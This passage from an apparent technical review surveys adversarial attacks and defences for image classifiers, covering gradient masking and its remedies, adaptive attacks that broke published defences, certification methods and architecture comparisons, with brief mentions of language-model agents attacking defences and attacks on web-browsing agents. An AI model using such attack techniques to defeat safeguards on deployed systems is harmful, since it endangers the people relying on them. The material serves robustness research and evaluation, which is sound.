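Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, most of them from papers at leading conferences. Accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure for all but one, and more than ten points lower for 13. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) support that caution in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*. They built 576 attacks by recombining parts of known ones, and found that the best attack depended heavily on the data, the threat model and whether the network had adversarial training. AutoAttack also does not show how far its result is from the worst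 case, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training procedure. For each batch of training images, the developers run PGD against the network, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. Each adjustment changes the network slightly, so the attack starts afresh with the next batch. The procedure thus looks for the weights that minimise adversarial risk, using PGD to approximate the maximum in the formula for that risk. A ten-step attack needs ten forward and backward passes through the network for each batch, in addition to the one that updates the weights, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as standard training.

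PGD may miss the maximum loss, so adversarial training may reduce a loss that is lower than the true worst case. Brau and colleagues stress that this training therefore gives no guarantee of robustness, and that testers can only measure its effect with further attacks. If the attack used in training is weak, the network may learn to resist that attack but few others.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients when it makes them useless for finding harmful changes but leaves the harmful changes in place. Suppose a developer rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD makes no progress. Yet every value is within 8 steps of a rounding threshold, so an attacker who can change each pixel by slightly more than 8 steps can push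 any pixel in the middle of the range across one, which changes the network's input by 16 steps. The rounding therefore raises the measured robustness even though it increases the attacker's possible effect.

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes and give a remedy for each:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | An operation such as rounding has no useful slope | Run the real operation forwards, but use the slope of a similar smooth function when computing the gradient |
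| Stochastic gradients | The defence makes random choices, so one gradient is a poor guide to the next | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long repeated computation shrinks or inflates the gradient until it is unusable | Rewrite the problem so that the search bypasses the repeated computation |

For the rounding example, the smooth substitute can be a function that returns its input unchanged. Its slope is always 1, which is wrong at any single point but matches the average slope of rounding over a wide enough range.

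"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists warning signs that a tester can easily check. A many-step attack should do better than a one-step attack, and an attack that uses gradients should do better than one that doesn't. Random sampling should not find errors where a gradient search finds none. A much larger perturbation budget should produce more errors, and an unlimited one should bring accuracy to zero. A result that breaks any of these rules suggests a fault in the attack, though a defence can pass every check and still mask its gradients.

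In one example from Croce and Hein, a CIFAR-10 network used an activation function called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image switch different values on and off, so the gradient at one point gives little information about nearby points. FAB failed on every image, leaving accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. All four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, compared with the robust accuracy of 52.4% that the network's designers had published.

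### Attacks designed for a particular defence

Athalye and colleagues applied their remedies to nine defences that the ICLR machine-learning conference accepted in 2018, all designed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. Within the budgets that the designers had chosen, the new attacks circumvented six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partly, reducing it to 55%. The two defences without masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, in line with its published claims.

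The lesson was to test each defence with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence. By 2020 nearly every new paper did so, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented them all, as reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. For most of the defences, accuracy under attack fell to that of a baseline network without the defence.

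The thirteen defences were chosen to cover different ideas, so the number that failed does not estimate the failure rate among all defences. But they were chosen before the results were known, and every result was reported, so the number is strong evidence that the designers' own tests were inadequate. The new attacks required only existing tools. Designers had often tested their defence with an attack that had broken a different one, without adapting it to their own. Many papers also claimed that combining their idea with adversarial training added robustness, but many of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

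Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. If they are right, a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack can expose a bad defence but can't establish that a new one is good. Their claim about automation may not last. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of published defences, and the best agent successfully attacked 21% of them. That result measures what agents could do in early 2025, and language models have improved greatly since. It does not show that the other 79% of implementations were sound. The benchmark's designers also warn that a successful attack is not a definitive break, because they may have simplified some defences or run them with poor settings. They report that later analysis had shown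 over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

Several tests from 2026 examined purification, which tries to remove the attacker's change before the image reaches the classifier. Some purifiers use a diffusion model, a generative network that removes noise from images over many steps. The randomness and repeated steps of these defences are both known causes of masked gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the defences' robustness for that reason, and one in which PGD with averaged gradients was more effective. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that a simple PGD-style attack built against one purifier also worked against others. The altered images still fooled the classifier even after the well-known purifier DiffPure had visibly changed them.

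Simpler clean-up methods do no better. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. When the attacker did not know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. Attacks designed for each defence lowered these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages, so the 95% interval for the 8.3% figure is wide, from 1.7% to 16.7%, but it does not overlap the interval for the 40.0% figure. The attack on the noise defence averaged its gradient over only two random draws per step, so a more thorough attack might lower accuracy further.

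*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more promising result for a CIFAR-10 network whose units behave like coupled oscillators. Trained without attacked images, the network had 76.63% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack for randomized networks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The researchers also ran attacks without gradients, attacks carried over from another network, and PGD with increasing numbers of steps to check for gradient masking.

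Still, there is more reason to be cautious about this figure than about the same figure for an adversarially trained network. The network again combines randomness with repeated computation, because its oscillators start from random states and are updated repeatedly. Robustness also dropped sharply when the dimension of the oscillators rose from 2 to 4, although clean accuracy improved. The drop could reflect a real property of the design or a change in how well the attacks work. The most informative next test would be an attack that outside researchers build specifically for this network.

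According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the defences that withstand adaptive tests are adversarial training and randomized smoothing, of which only randomized smoothing has a proof of robustness.

### Randomized smoothing

A certificate is easy to compute for a linear classifier, because the distance from an image to a flat boundary has a simple formula. Exact methods exist for neural networks, but as of 2019 they had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 internal values. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this problem by building a new classifier from the original network. Given an image, the new classifier makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value of each copy, labels each copy with the original network, and returns the most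 common label.

Let p be the probability that the original network gives a noisy copy the winning label, with p above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change to the image with an ℓ2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority vote, where Φ⁻¹ has the same meaning as before.

The proof considers the least favourable network. When an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and some copies cross into regions with a different label. For a given p, the winning label loses the most support if the boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. Its probability is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), where |δ| is the length of the shift. This stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With a boundary of any other shape, the label loses less support, so the guarantee holds for every network. Ford and colleagues used the same formula, σΦ⁻¹(p),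 for the distance from an image to the nearest error of a linear classifier, with p equal to one minus the error rate in noise.

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With input values on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to that radius could change one colour value by 163 of its 255 brightness steps, or 100 values by 16 steps each, without changing the answer. In an image with 150,528 input values, the noise has a typical length of 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194, about 300 times the certified radius.

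The exact value of p is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies and use a lower confidence limit in its place. If 90,000 copies receive the winning label, the limit is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63. The certificate then has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also caps the radius at about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example, even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label. On ImageNet, computing one certificate took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time.

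The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. It ensures only that a prediction is stable, so a wrong prediction can also be certified. Certified accuracy counts only certified predictions that are correct. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain by bringing the vote close enough to a tie, without changing the true majority.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 with a smoothed classifier that had 67% clean accuracy. At radius 3 they certified 12%.

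### Certificates from the network's design

The main alternative for ℓ2 changes is to limit how fast a network's output can vary. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The difference between two class scores can then shrink by at most √2 · L for each unit of ℓ2 change, so if the winning class leads the next one by a margin M, the predicted class cannot change within a radius of M/(√2 · L). With L = 1 and a lead of 0.9, the radius is again 0.64. Computing the certificate takes a single run of the network, with no sampling and no chance of error.

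A useful value of L is hard to find. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives a valid value, but in an ordinary network the product is so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of at most 1 and train for large margins. The attention layers in most current language models have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (the type of network built around attention) with certificates comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

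*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest results of this kind. Its largest CIFAR-10 network has 92.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracy of 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. On ImageNet at radius 1, its best network has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. Seven years earlier, Cohen and colleagues had certified 37% at that radius using smoothing, with 57% clean accuracy, although on a sample of only 500 images. Smoothing thus still certifies a larger share of ImageNet images at this radius, but its certificates have a small chance of being wrong.

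### The interval between proof and attack

A network's true robust accuracy on the test set lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Without certificates, the lower bound is zero, and without an attack, the upper bound is the clean accuracy.

| Network and budget | Clean accuracy | Certified | Under attack | Interval for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, trained for certificates, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 98.38% | 93.32% | 93.96% | 93.32% to 93.96% |
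| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, ℓ2 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | not reported | 81.7% to 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, ℓ2 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | not reported | 55.8% to 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, best in Bunzel's comparison, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | none | 75.28% | 0% to 75.28% |

In Croce and Hein's results for the handwritten-digit network, attacks and certificates together leave only 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided, so the robustness gap must lie between 4.42 and 5.06 points. Even for this network, the 96.38% accuracy under attack that its designers had published was too high, because it came from an earlier, weaker attack.

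The CIFAR-10 intervals are much wider, and combining the rows would not narrow them, because the rows describe different networks under different budgets. The ℓ∞ budget allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about four times the ℓ2 budget of 108/255, or 0.42. A certificate at that ℓ2 radius covers every ℓ∞ change only up to about 2/255, a quarter of the standard ℓ∞ budget.

The adversarially trained network's true worst-case accuracy is probably not far below 75%, although the proven lower limit is zero. Attacks have been reducing the scores of such networks for years, but usually by only a few points at a time. This estimate is based on the record of failed attacks, and nobody has proved it.

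## The gap in image classifiers, by architecture and training

The robustness gap depends on a network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and its training. Two kinds of architecture dominate image classification. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image, so each layer combines information from neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to combine information from patches anywhere in the image. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2021 about which resists attack better. Much of the disagreement comes from comparisons between networks that also differed in training or size, or that faced different attacks.

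### Networks with ordinary training

Rossolini attacked four ordinarily trained networks on 2,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 4/255. ViT-B is a vision transformer and the other three are convolutional. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded.

| Network | One step (fast gradient sign) | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
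| VGG-16 | 97.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| WideResNet-101 | 87.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| ViT-B | 64.5% | 96.2% | 99.7% |

ViT-B withstands the one-step attack on about 35% of images, and ResNet-50 on 7%. With 20 steps, both figures are below 1%, so ViT-B's apparent advantage came from the weakness of the one-step attack.

The one-step results also fail one of Athalye and colleagues' checks, which is that a much larger budget should produce more errors. When Rossolini doubled the budget to 8/255, the one-step attack succeeded on slightly fewer images for all three convolutional networks. For ResNet-50, the success rate fell from 92.9% to 90.9%.

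The transformer keeps an advantage when the attack budget is much smaller. Under an ℓ2 limit of 1.0, the 20-step attack succeeded on 99.9% of images against ResNet-50 and 86.6% against ViT-B. For comparison, changing every value of an ImageNet image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern with AutoAttack. With ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, accuracy was 17.8% for a ResNet-50 and 22.1% for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. With ε = 4/255, it was 0.0% for both.

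At the standard attack budgets, ordinary networks have about zero robust accuracy, so their robustness gap is their entire clean accuracy. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinary ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy on ImageNet, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% and 0.00%. Raising such a network's clean accuracy widens the gap. These budgets also can't show which architecture is more robust, because every ordinary network scores about the same.

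Differences between networks do appear at smaller attack budgets. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 ImageNet networks in the ARES-Bench benchmark and plotted accuracy under attack against the budget. Among the normally trained networks, some with high clean accuracy lost it especially fast as the budget grew, while the plain vision transformer (ViT) kept its accuracy longest. Pre-training on a larger image collection made ViT more robust but made Swin, a newer transformer, less robust. Liu and colleagues warn that these findings apply only to normal training, since all of these networks are much less robust than adversarially trained ones.

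### Four robustly trained ImageNet networks

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four adversarially trained networks with human judgements and reported the networks' accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images. All four were trained with a three-step PGD attack to resist changes of up to 4/255. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional, though the ConvNeXt family, introduced in 2022, borrows several design features from transformers. ViT-B/16 and Swin-L are transformers. Swin computes attention within small windows and progressively merges patches, which gives it a hierarchical structure like a convolutional network's.

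| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 28.8 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 25.0 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% | 18.7 points |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% | 17.4 points |

Adversarial training leaves a gap of 17 to 29 points, whereas an ordinary network's would be about 75. The network with the highest clean accuracy also has the smallest gap, but this doesn't show that architecture is the cause. Swin-L has over four times as many weights as ResNet-101. ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule, a different optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) and weaker augmentation (random alteration of the training images).

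The sample of 1,000 images also limits the precision of comparisons between these gaps. Each gap is the proportion of images that the network labels correctly without the attack but incorrectly under it, so the usual standard error formula for a proportion applies. The 95% interval is 17.4 ± 2.3 points for Swin-L and 28.8 ± 2.8 for ResNet-101, so the difference between those two is real. The difference of 1.3 points between Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L could easily be chance.

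On the 5,000 images of the standard RobustBench ImageNet test, the difference nearly disappears. Croce and colleagues list Swin-L with 78.92% clean and 59.56% robust accuracy, a gap of 19.4 points, and ConvNeXt-L with 78.02% and 58.48%, a gap of 19.5. The 1,000 images seem slightly easier. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more robust networks on them, and all 17 scored higher than on RobustBench's images, both with and without an attack, by at most about three points. This affects the absolute figures much more than comparisons between networks, because every network was tested on the same images.

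### One architecture, four training recipes

The effect of training is easiest to see when the architecture stays the same. Four groups (Mo et al., Rodríguez-Muñoz et al., Xu et al., and Liu et al.) each trained a robust version of Swin-B, a transformer with 87.8 million weights. The table shows their results on the same 1,000 images.

| Trained by | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Robustness gap |
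|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | 75.3% | 38.8% | 36.5 points |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 79.1% | 53.1% | 26.0 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 77.6% | 57.7% | 19.9 points |
| Liu and colleagues | 76.6% | 57.3% | 19.3 points |

The gap differs by up to 17 points within a single architecture, compared with 11 points between ResNet-101 and Swin-L. Higher clean accuracy can also widen the gap. The version by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues has a gap 6.1 points wider than the one by Xu and colleagues, and 1.5 of those points come from its higher clean accuracy.

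Liu and colleagues measured how much individual parts of a recipe matter, using Swin-S, a smaller network of the same family. They started from plain adversarial training and added one technique at a time:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 73.9% | 48.7% | 25.2 points |
| + random distortions of the images | 74.5% | 49.7% | 24.8 points |
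| + Mixup | 76.4% | 54.9% | 21.5 points |
| + label smoothing | 76.9% | 55.4% | 21.5 points |
| + weight averaging | 76.6% | 55.6% | 21.0 points |

Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, accounts for 5.2 of the 6.9 points gained under attack. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence, and weight averaging uses a running average of the weights during training. The effects of these two methods here are too small to tell from chance with 1,000 images. Liu and colleagues say augmentation helps by reducing overfitting, because adversarial training easily fits the particular attack patterns used in training and more varied images make this harder.

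Starting from pretrained weights can also lower accuracy. A ViT-B that started from the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, reached 42.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 49.7% for one that started from random weights. Its clean accuracy was also lower, at 69.0% instead of 74.7%.

### Network size

Larger networks had smaller gaps in every family that Liu and colleagues trained. The table gives the gap in percentage points. For ResNet, the three columns are the versions with 50, 101 and 152 layers.

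| Family | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (convolutional) | 32.9 | 28.8 | 25.7 |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 23.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| ViT (transformer) | 27.0 | 25.0 | not trained |
| Swin (transformer) | 21.0 | 19.3 | 17.4 |

The gap narrows as models get larger because accuracy under attack rises more than clean accuracy. From the smallest ConvNeXt to the largest, clean accuracy rose by 1.5 points and accuracy under attack rose by 5.8 points. For ResNet, the increases were 5.4 and 12.6 points.

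The middle-sized ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin have almost the same number of weights, so comparing their gaps is a fairer test of architecture than comparing those of the four networks in Reznik and colleagues' study. The convolutional ConvNeXt's gap is within about a point of Swin's, while the gaps of the two transformers, ViT and Swin, differ by almost six points, so whether a network uses attention is a poor guide to its gap.

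Even ViT's larger gap may be due in large part to its training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained both ViT and ConvNeXt after replacing each model's first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers. On the 1,000 images, their ViT-B had 76.8% clean accuracy and 56.0% under attack, a gap of 20.8 points, compared with 25.0 for the ViT-B that Liu and colleagues trained. Their ConvNeXt-B had a gap of 18.6 points.

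The gaps for the two smaller networks were even closer. The accuracy of the ViT-S, with 22.8 million weights, fell from 73.4% to 49.5% under attack, a gap of 23.9 points. The accuracy of the ConvNeXt-T, with 28.6 million, fell from 73.4% to 50.1%, a gap of 23.3 points. The 0.6-point difference is well within the sampling error, and the ConvNeXt-T is also slightly larger.

These results still come from a single trained copy of each network, so they can't separate the effect of a network's design from the effect of its random initial weights, a limitation Reznik and colleagues point out in their own comparison.

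### The dispute over transformers

The dispute began with reports that vision transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues objected that the comparisons were unfair. Some compared a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with a ViT-B, which has about 86 million, and the two networks also differed in training data, training time and augmentation.

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has about 22 million weights. After 100 passes through the ImageNet training images, the ordinary versions had nearly equal clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. They then trained both architectures adversarially with ε = 4/255. They also trained a second ResNet-50 with a different activation function, the simple operation a network performs on each value between layers.

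| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 26.41% | 40.4 points |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 35.51% | 31.9 points |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 35.50% | 31.0 points |

ReLU, the usual activation function in convolutional networks, sets negative values to zero, so its slope jumps at zero. GELU, the usual choice in transformers, is a smooth version of ReLU. Earlier work had suggested that the jump in slope weakens adversarial training. Under attack, the transformer was nine points more accurate than the standard ResNet-50, and replacing the ResNet's ReLU with GELU eliminated the difference.

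Bai and colleagues could not match every training setting between DeiT-S and ResNet-50. DeiT-S needs strong augmentation, but with full augmentation from the start its adversarial training collapsed, leaving it with about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack. When they increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes, it reached about 44%. With ResNet-50's optimiser and no strong augmentation, DeiT-S trained stably, but its accuracy under a 100-step attack was 31.9% instead of 40.3%. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with DeiT-S's optimiser.

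Researchers comparing two networks can therefore train both with the same recipe, which handicaps one of them, or train each with a recipe that suits it, which leaves open how much more tuning would help either. Bai and colleagues used separate recipes and showed that a ResNet can match a transformer of similar size. This refutes the claim that transformers are inherently more robust, but it doesn't show that architecture has no effect. They also trained with a one-step attack to save computation, so better training might raise both scores.

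An attack with small textured patches gave a similar result. Four patches covering at most 10% of the image left the ordinary ResNet-50 with 19.7% accuracy and the ordinary DeiT-S with 47.7%. Bai and colleagues suspected that augmentation explained the difference, because DeiT-S had trained on images with pieces of other images pasted in, a technique called CutMix. ResNet-50 reached 49.1% when trained with CutMix alone, and 52.4% when random distortions were added.

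In other comparisons, Tang and colleagues found transformers more robust, while Mahmood and colleagues found no advantage. Liu and colleagues attribute the conflicting findings to different perturbation budgets. That explanation fits the results for ordinary networks, where DeiT-S outscores ResNet-50 at a budget of a quarter of a brightness step, but both score zero at four steps.

Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that adversarial training works much better on transformers, but in their results section they describe convolutional networks as competitive and only slightly worse. The scores support the second description. Under attack, Swin-L, a transformer, leads ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, by 2.2 points on the 1,000 images and by 1.1 points on RobustBench's 5,000, where each score has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The middle-sized versions of the two are 0.3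 points apart on the RobustBench images. ViT-B, another transformer, is seven points behind ConvNeXt-B in Liu and colleagues' test.

Liu and colleagues believe that the features shared by ConvNeXt and recent transformers matter most: cutting the image into patches, combining information over larger areas, and using fewer activation and normalisation layers. This is plausible, but they did not vary these features one at a time. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, built such features into purely convolutional networks and made them at least as robust as transformers, but they measured robustness on images from unfamiliar distributions, with no attacker. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, found no clear winner between ConvNeXt and transformers, but this comparison also used shifted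 data, so neither result shows how the architectures compare under attack.

*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, agrees that early claims for them relied on unfair comparisons. It also reports that ViT, DeiT and Swin lose accuracy faster than ResNet when small changes affect an image's phase, the part of its frequency content that encodes where edges and shapes are. Which architecture is more robust may therefore also depend on the kind of change an attacker makes. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that the comparisons so far are largely empirical and don't analyse how attention affects adversarial training.

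Under attacks that change pixel values by up to 4/255, modern convolutional networks and transformers score within about two points of each other in the best-matched comparisons. Changing the training recipe changed Swin-B's score by nearly 19 points. A developer who wants a robust classifier therefore has more to gain from the choice of training recipe than from the choice of architecture.

### Averages and leaders on RobustBench

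Bunzel gives average accuracies for the 186 robust networks on RobustBench, in four settings. For each setting, the table adds the network with the highest robust accuracy currently on RobustBench. The robust accuracy shown for these top networks is the lowest that any accepted attack has produced, while Bunzel's averages use AutoAttack alone.

| Setting | Networks | Average clean | Average robust | Average gap | Leader's clean | Leader's robust | Leader's gap |
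|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 34.05 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 15.43 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 10.57 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 34.49 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.56 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 26.43 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 18.94 |

The averages cover what robustness researchers have submitted since 2018, including old networks and failed defences. They are not representative of the classifiers people normally use, most of which have had no adversarial training.

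Similar gaps in points can also represent different proportional losses. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have images of the same size, but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten. The average gaps are almost equal, yet the attack removes about 39% of the average network's correct answers on CIFAR-10 and about 52% on CIFAR-100, because the average network has fewer correct answers on CIFAR-100 before the attack.

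Bunzel names a different leader in all four settings, each a network with an added component called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. On CIFAR-10, the MeanSparse network had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. An adaptive attack that used a smooth substitute when computing the component's gradient lowered this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. RobustBench records that a similar attack on CIFAR-100 lowered a MeanSparse network's accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, again just below the 42.66% of the network without MeanSparse. MeanSparse had made the networks harder for AutoAttack to test without making them more robust. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same for many additions to adversarial training.

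The newest networks on RobustBench date from 2024, so better ones may now exist. The oscillator network of Habibi and colleagues scored 76.63% on CIFAR-10, which would rank first if the score held up. But RobustBench doesn't accept networks with random components, because randomness can mask gradients.

The leading architecture also differs by dataset, with a Swin transformer first on ImageNet and a WideResNet, a convolutional network, first on CIFAR-10. The best transformer on CIFAR-10 ranks 44th, with 57.58%. This is weak evidence against transformers, because the leading WideResNets were trained on much more data, including tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images made with generative models.

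The effect of that data is visible in versions of a single large network, WideResNet-70-16:

| Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% | 28.2 points |
| 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% | 24.3 points |
| 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% | 22.6 points |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.6 points |

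The recipes probably differed in other ways too, so the data may not account for all of the 13.6-point rise in robust accuracy. Still, a much smaller 18-layer network trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 58.50%, slightly more than the large network did without any.

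## What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually misclassify more unaltered images than ordinary networks do, although extra training images raised both the clean and the robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16. Researchers disagree about what causes this loss of accuracy. If average-case and worst-case performance inherently conflict, no training method can eliminate it, but developers can reduce it if it comes from too little data, too small a network or a poor training method.

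### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known argument that robustness unavoidably lowers ordinary accuracy, using an artificial task. Each input has a label, +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. Each of d weak features is a noisy number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is tiny.

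Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of one weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01. The average is then typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

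An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that uses this average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses it alone keeps its 95% accuracy.

Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help. Out of 1,000 inputs, about 50 have a misleading strong feature, so a classifier can score above 95% only by following the weak features on some of those 50. Under attack, the strong and weak features also disagree on the other 950 inputs, and the classifier can't tell these apart from the 50. If it follows the weak features on a fifth of the 50, its clean accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, but it gets a fifth of the 950 wrong under attack, and its robust accuracy is 76%. At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most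 19%. In general, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the strong feature is correct (0.95 in this example).

More training data can't remove this conflict, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. But the proof requires a strong feature that is sometimes wrong and an attack budget large enough to make one class's weak features look just like the other's. Not every task has this structure. In Go, a move that wins against the best reply also wins against every other reply.

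Tsipras and colleagues don't claim that photographs must have this structure, and they also make a weaker argument that doesn't depend on it. Even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks may get part of their accuracy from weak features, and would lose that part when trained to ignore them.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

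robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error, or the robustness gap, is the share of inputs that it gets right without an attack but that are close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

The split is true by definition, so it doesn't show that reducing one part must increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example where reducing one does increase the other. They divide a line into short segments of length ε, with labels that alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that labels every segment correctly has no natural error, but an attacker with budget ε can always reach a neighbouring segment, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels everything positive has 50% natural error and 50% robust error. The example depends on a budget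 large enough to move an input to where the other label is correct, and the usual threat models for images exclude such budgets.

Their training method, TRADES, adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image to a weighted penalty for how much an attack can change the network's output. Developers choose the penalty's weight, 1/λ. The table shows the effect of this weight on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and on a small network trained on the MNIST digits. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under PGD attack.

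| Weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

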